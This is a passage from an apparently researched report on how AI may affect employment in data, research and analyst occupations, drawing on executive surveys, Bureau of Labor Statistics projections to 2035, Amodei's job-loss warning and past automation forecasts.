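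Their expectations were more negative. Although 63 percent expected no effect, 18 percent expected a small decrease and 8 percent expected one of more than 5 percent. On average, they expected employment to fall by 0.7 percent over three years, which Yotzov and colleagues equate to about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries. American executives expected a fall of 1.2 percent and British executives 1.4 percent. If the American rate continued for ten years, a workforce would shrink by about 4 percent, far less than a quarter.

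To calculate the averages, Yotzov and colleagues assume that every expected decrease of more than 5 percent is 7.5 percent. If the 8 percent of firms that gave this answer planned to cut a fifth of their jobs, the average across all firms would be −1.7 percent instead of −0.7 percent. This survey design works well for counting the firms that expect any change, but poorly for detecting a few that plan very large cuts.

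#### Fewer hires or more dismissals

Some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce employment were asked how they would do it. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving, which could include dismissals. Dismissals would therefore account for at most a third of the loss, so an occupation that shrank in this way would not meet the working threshold for mass layoffs, however many jobs it lost. Only half of the firms in one month's survey were eligible for this question, and they answered for their whole workforce, not for analysts specifically.

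Plans can also change quickly. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8 percent over three years, and less than a year later they expected 1.4 percent. If AI saves more labour than employers foresee, they may not be able to shrink fast enough by hiring less.

The executives' answers are worth taking seriously because the central banks check who is answering, and executives in these panels have predicted their firms' employment for the coming year fairly accurately. But forecasting AI's effect over three years is a different task from forecasting total employment over one. The executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28 percent did not use it at all. Their answers also can't cover firms that don't exist yet, which may create new jobs or take business from existing firms.

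Employees were more optimistic. About 3,000 people in the United States answered the same questions in December 2025, and on average they expected AI to raise employment at their firm by 0.5 percent over three years. This may be because they understand what AI can't do better than their managers, or because they don't know as much about the managers' plans.

#### The survey that asked about technical staff

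Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 748 American financial executives similar questions in late 2025 and early 2026. Most came from a regular survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. After adjusting the answers to match the mix of American firms, the researchers calculated that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026. Executives at large companies expected cuts, while those at smaller ones expected to add a few jobs.

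According to Fortune, 44 percent of the executives planned some job cuts related to AI, and the expected loss came to about 502,000 jobs, roughly half of them white-collar. Challenger had counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI by the end of November. The executives may have overestimated what AI would do in 2026, but the two numbers also measure different things. A company that expects to employ ten fewer people because of AI can do so entirely through attrition, and Challenger's count will probably not include those jobs.

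This survey comes closest to covering research and data jobs. The executives expected the share of their workforce in routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points over three years. They expected the share in skilled technical jobs to grow. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, puts that increase at about 1.35 points by 2028 and lists data scientists and analysts among these jobs. When the executives described AI's effects in their own words, office and administrative work had the most mentions of replacement relative to mentions of improvement. Data entry was a typical example.

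The result is moderately good news for data scientists and bad news for data entry clerks, and it agrees with the employment counts so far. But the technical category also includes engineers, so its share could grow even if companies hired fewer analysts. The executives also said AI was most helpful in marketing and product development, which are central to market research analysts' work. AI could make those analysts more productive or let marketing managers do without them.

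#### How many firms cut, and how many added

S&P Global, which sells financial data and research, asked businesses around the world whether adopting AI had increased or decreased their staff. De Lima, Johnston and Malin subtracted the percentage of firms that had cut jobs from the percentage that had added them. The result was −5 points for the past twelve months, and the forecast for the next twelve was −2 points. Among large companies, the figures were −8 and −13 points, while the forecast among small companies was +3 points.

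These balances count firms rather than jobs. Suppose that, out of 100 firms, 20 cut one job each because of AI and 15 add ten jobs each. The balance is −5 points, although the firms together have gained 130 jobs. If the firms that cut jobs are much larger than the firms that add them, the balance could instead understate the loss.

De Lima and colleagues also found that only 24 percent of organisations listed lower headcount as an aim of their AI projects, compared with 64 percent that wanted more efficient processes. A company that makes its processes more efficient can end up needing fewer people, so the stated aims don't rule out job losses. Only 22 percent of AI projects aimed for a system that works without human intervention. The uses that firms considered highly automatable included two kinds of financial analysts' work, asset valuation and financial planning and analysis, but fewer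 firms had adopted these than had adopted summarising or writing tools.

Job losses were much more widespread than the losses firms attributed to AI. Of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide, 83 percent had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. With so many companies shrinking for various reasons, executives may find it hard to judge which of the lost jobs would still exist without AI.

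#### Beginners and experienced staff

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked managers at about 1,250 firms how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. On average, they expected to hire somewhat fewer entry-level staff (2.68 on a scale where 3 meant no change), with a smaller reduction for experienced staff (about 2.83). The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the scale records only the direction of the change, not how many people a firm would hire.

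The managers' answers fit the payroll evidence that hiring has fallen most among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. They don't confirm that AI caused the decline, because news about AI and entry-level workers may influence what managers expect.

### Young mathematicians reconsidering their careers

Researchers can also leave a field before any employer dismisses them. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), the MIT mathematicians Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 85 percent were graduate students. When asked whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months, 69.9 percent said less likely.

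AI had just begun to solve well-known research problems in mathematics, and news of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came out while the organisers were preparing the survey. Nearly all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems. Opinions may have changed again since.

The 268 respondents are not a random sample, so the 70 percent figure should not be applied to all young mathematicians. Brandenberger and colleagues asked acquaintances at other universities to forward the questionnaire to their departments, and it also spread through group chats at conferences. Mathematicians worried about AI probably had more reason to fill it in. The three organisers describe the survey as an informal temperature check.

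The question also left out the size of the change and its cause. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 percent gave the same answer as someone who had almost decided to leave. The survey was about AI, so most respondents probably had AI in mind, but some may have been thinking of cuts to research funding.

Their written comments describe ways AI could reduce the number of research jobs without layoffs. One respondent feared that a university would stop funding a postdoctoral post at $40,000 a year and instead pay $2,000 for a professor's use of AI. Another would prefer to leave if mathematics came to mean working mainly through AI, even if a job were available. A third thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with what AI produces.

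If many of them leave, some may compete with other graduates for data science or statistics jobs, just as scientists who lose their posts to funding cuts can. One respondent was already wondering whether to study something more applied.

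## Forecasts for 2030 to 2035

US government forecasters expect employers to need more data scientists, economists and financial analysts in 2035 than in 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030. The forecasters and Amodei disagree mainly about how quickly AI will change how employers work.

### The official projections

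In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that total employment would grow by 3.5 percent, or 5.9 million jobs, from 2025 to 2035, down from 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports link slower job growth partly to the sharp drop in immigration, and the projected slowdown is not a forecast of job losses from AI.

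| Occupation or group | Projected change, 2025 to 2035 | Main reasons the bureau gives |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | +34.6% | Businesses want to develop and use AI and other digital tools |
| Computer and information research scientists | +21.8% | The same |
| All life, physical and social science occupations | +7.5% | More research in biotechnology, manufacturing and AI |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | +7.3% | Spread of digital tools and AI |
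| Financial analysts | +7% | More data to assess, more global investing |
| Economists | +5% | Use of large data sets in pricing and advertising |
| All office and administrative occupations | −4.0% | Automation, including AI |
| Survey researchers | −5% | Data mining and social media data replace some interviews |
| Data entry keyers | −25.5% | AI, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text |

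Data USA's *Data entry keyers* gives the figure for data entry keyers, and TechInformed gives the bureau's reasons for it. FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* reports that the bureau expects 95,400 more data scientists, which implies growth from about 276,000 to 371,000.

Data entry is the only occupation in the table that the bureau expects to lose at least a quarter of its jobs, the size of loss used in the working threshold for mass layoffs. The projected fall of 25.5 percent over ten years averages 2.9 percent a year. Data entry jobs declined faster between 2021 and 2025, at 3.6 percent a year, so the projection looks cautious. Attrition alone could account for the entire projected loss.

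The bureau's explanations for several other jobs hardly mention AI. BLS's *Financial Analysts* attributes the projected growth to new businesses, foreign markets and growing volumes of data, and doesn't mention AI, although these jobs are highly exposed to it. BLS's *Economists* doesn't mention AI either, but warns that employment will depend partly on government budgets. The federal government alone employs 26 percent of economists.

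### How the bureau makes a projection

The bureau starts with the number of people likely to want work in 2035. From this it projects the size of the economy, then the output and employment of about 300 industries, and finally the number of jobs in about 800 occupations within them.

Suppose the insurance industry has 1 million employees, of whom 1 percent are data scientists, and the bureau expects the industry to grow to 1.05 million employees and the data scientists' share to rise to 1.3 percent. (These figures are invented.) The industry would then have 13,650 data scientists instead of 10,000, an increase of 36.5 percent. Most of this increase comes from the larger share, as it does in the real projection, in which data scientists' share of all US jobs rises by about 30 percent (1.346 / 1.035 ≈ 1.30).

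The bureau's staff can adjust these shares for AI. According to BLS slides for the National Academies, they used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, then considered whether AI would make workers more productive, replace them or increase demand for them. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes the approach, with case studies from an earlier round of projections. In the newest round, most of the changes are in computing, media, business, sales, office and legal work, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. The staff adjust conservatively, and only where they find convincing evidence of a change.

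#### Full employment in 2035

The bureau assumes that nearly everyone who wants a job in 2035 will have one, so its projections can't show AI causing mass unemployment, whatever they show for individual occupations. If the staff expected AI to eliminate a million office jobs, the projections would include roughly a million more jobs elsewhere.

Faster progress in AI would not necessarily change the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections either. The bureau says that if productivity growth rose by the same amount in every industry, it would project higher output but the same employment. Projected employment would change only if the boost were larger in some industries than in others, and the bureau has no data to estimate those differences.

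#### Technology at its historical pace

The other main assumption is that technology and productivity will advance about as fast as they have in the past. The bureau warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It describes the projections as a scenario that depends on its assumptions rather than a forecast.

The projected 34.6 percent growth in data science is therefore evidence of strong demand for the work. The bureau has not tried to model what would happen if AI learned to do most of that work, so the projection doesn't show that data scientists would keep their jobs in that case.

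The projected growth gives data scientists some protection if AI saves more labour by 2035 than the bureau has allowed for. If demand responds to lower prices as in the simple formula, employment is multiplied by the projected growth factor and by (1 − *s*)^(1 − ε), where *s* is the extra share of labour saved and ε is the elasticity of demand. The table gives the extra saving that would leave each occupation with a quarter fewer jobs than in 2025.

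| Occupation | Extra saving needed if ε = 0 | Extra saving needed if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 44% | 69% |
| Financial analysts | 30% | 51% |
| Economists | 29% | 49% |
| Survey researchers | 21% | 38% |

If ε is 0.5, the 47 percent saving calculated earlier for computer and mathematical jobs would leave 2 percent fewer data scientists than in 2025, because projected growth would offset nearly all of the loss. Under the same conditions, the number of survey researchers would fall by about 31 percent.

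The bureau also projects employment only for the final year, 2035. An occupation could grow until 2031 and then shrink, or lose jobs early and recover, and still match the projection.

#### Do exposed jobs have worse projections?

Massenkoff and McCrory compared Anthropic's measure of observed exposure with the bureau's previous round of projections. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of additional exposure. On average, the bureau expected a job with 65 percent exposure, such as market research analyst, to grow about four points less over the decade than a job with none. That is small compared with the 60-point gap between data scientists and data entry keyers in the new projections.

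The result is also weak evidence that exposure leads to job losses. The bureau's staff had already used exposure scores to decide which occupations to examine for AI effects, so some relationship between exposure and the bureau's projections was likely. But Massenkoff and McCrory found no such relationship with the older theoretical scores from Eloundou and colleagues, which were among those the staff used, so the result can't be entirely circular.

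### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, five years before the bureau's projections end.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to become better than people at most office work within a few years, and employers to move from using it to help workers to using it to replace them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated this warning and argued that earlier technologies are a poor guide, partly because AI is improving faster than they did. He also argued that AI covers so many mental abilities at once that a dismissed analyst may find it can do the next job too, and that developers can train new models on the tasks current ones do badly. If established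 companies are slow to adopt AI, he expects new companies to take their business.

The warning's unemployment forecast is easy to check, because the government publishes the rate every month. Its forecast for entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to check, because they are not an official category. The nearest figures cover workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Their employment at ADP's clients fell by 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, or 3.2 percent a year. To be down by half in May 2030, even counting the losses since 2022, it would have to fall by almost 14 percent a year after June 2026, more than four times as fast.

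The warning's two parts are also hard to reconcile. The Burning Glass Institute counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States. If a fifth of them were entry-level, losing half of those would put 3.2 million people out of work, or roughly 2 percent of the labour force. Unemployment of 10 percent would require a much broader definition of white-collar work, or heavy losses among experienced workers as well.

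#### Economists' replies

Many economists doubt that companies will adopt AI so quickly. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would take over 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. He treated about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy, as exposed to AI and assumed that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those.

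The 23 percent figure comes from research on computer vision, where a company often has to buy cameras and train a system for its own premises. Language models cost much less to start using. The average for the whole economy is also a poor guide to analysts' jobs. If nearly all of a statistician's tasks are exposed and companies automate 23 percent of those tasks, they automate over a fifth of the job.

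Clients may also order enough additional reports to keep analysts busy. That would help beginners only if employers gave them the work that AI can't do, and much of that work requires experience.

It is too early to call the warning wrong. Employment records so far show nothing like the outcome he described, but most of the five years remain, and he expected the losses to come once AI was much more capable than it was in 2025.

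### What employers and AI researchers expect

For its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,000 large employers in 55 economies which jobs they expected to grow or shrink by 2030. They expected data analysts and scientists to be among the fastest-growing occupations and data entry clerks among the fastest-declining. About four in ten employers expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks. These answers agree with the bureau's projections for both occupations, but the employers gave them before the large improvements in AI in 2026.

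The organisation also turns employers' answers into worldwide totals, which have changed dramatically from one edition to the next:

| Edition | Forecast for | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |

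The editions cover different countries, periods and numbers of workers, so some of the variation comes from the method. They also include trends other than AI, such as ageing populations and the move to green energy. Nobody counts how many jobs employers create and displace worldwide, so the totals forecast for 2022 and 2025 can't be checked. The rankings of occupations are more useful because they can be checked against national statistics.

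AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). When asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When asked the same about every *occupation*, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

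Both questions are about what machines could do rather than whether employers would use them, and both cover all work, including plumbing and surgery. A forecast for statisticians or market researchers alone would presumably be earlier. The 69-year gap is still a good reason not to rely on any single date from such a survey.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Earlier warnings about office jobs mostly identified work that could be moved or automated, and much of that work stayed where it was. The economist Alan Blinder estimated in *How Many US Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2009) that companies might be able to move 22 to 29 percent of US jobs abroad within a decade or two. He ranked computer programmers and data entry keyers as the most offshorable. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that most of the jobs he considered vulnerable were still growing healthily a decade later. Blinder had estimated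 how many jobs companies could move, but many readers took this as a prediction that they would move them all.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 percent of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. An algorithm then used those judgements to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on how much creativity, social skill and dexterity it required.

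The table compares their probabilities for research and data jobs with the change in employment between May 2021 and May 2025 in the bureau's employer survey.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation, 2013 estimate | Change in jobs, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 99% | −14% |
| Market research analysts | 61% | +24% |
| Economists | 43% | +14% |
| Financial analysts | 23% | +24% |
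| Survey researchers | 23% | −6% |
| Statisticians | 22% | −7% |
| Operations research analysts | 4% | +10% |

Frey and Osborne were right about data entry, but their other probabilities were little help. They gave market research analysts a much higher probability of automation than statisticians, yet the number of analysts grew while the number of statisticians fell. Four years is a short test, and changes in job titles affect some of the counts. Frey and Osborne also estimated what computers could do, not how many people employers would need.

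In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations often cited as threatened by AI and robots. He found little support for the idea that they were losing jobs at an accelerating rate. The bureau cites his article as evidence that technology usually changes occupations gradually. The article came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, so we can't use it to judge whether generative AI is different.

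The bureau's own record is better but not impressive. According to Massenkoff and McCrory, its occupational projections have usually been in the right direction but have added little to a straight-line extension of past trends.

The number of data scientists rose by about 39,000 a year between 2021 and 2025. Ten more years at that rate would add 391,000 jobs, four times as many as the bureau expects. The bureau is probably right to be more cautious, since part of the recent growth came from the hiring boom and from new job titles. But this means its forecast of 34.6 percent growth depends on its staff's judgement about a young occupation with hardly any track record.

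### Is the past still a guide?

These failed warnings are reasons to expect slower job losses than Amodei does, but they are weaker reasons because AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used figures from OpenAI to measure how quickly the company's models were getting better at predicting OpenAI code they had not seen. The prediction error, called pretraining loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the computing power and data used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

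The finding makes it risky to assume that AI's abilities will keep growing at the rate of 2022 to 2025, but it doesn't mean that AI will replace analysts seven times faster. The figures cover one company's models and less than a year of rapid improvement. A model that predicts code better is usually better at other work too, though not proportionally, and predicting text doesn't give a model access to an insurer's databases.

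Experts have sometimes greatly underestimated how quickly AI would advance. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in less than three. Forecasts of job losses, however, have usually overestimated how quickly technology would eliminate jobs.

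Both errors are possible at once because employers take time to reorganise work around a new technology. BLS notes that displacement has typically taken longer than technologists expect. With a ten-year delay, staffing in 2035 would mostly reflect the AI of 2025, which could complete hardly any freelance projects to a client's standard. It would mostly reflect the AI of 2032 if the delay were three years, and nobody can confidently describe what that AI will be able to do.

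The ten-year delay is probably too long for data work, where a company can switch to a better model without rebuilding much. But most executives in the central banks' surveys had seen no effect of AI on their workforce by January 2026. Even with a three-year delay, most of the effect of the 2026 models would be still to come.
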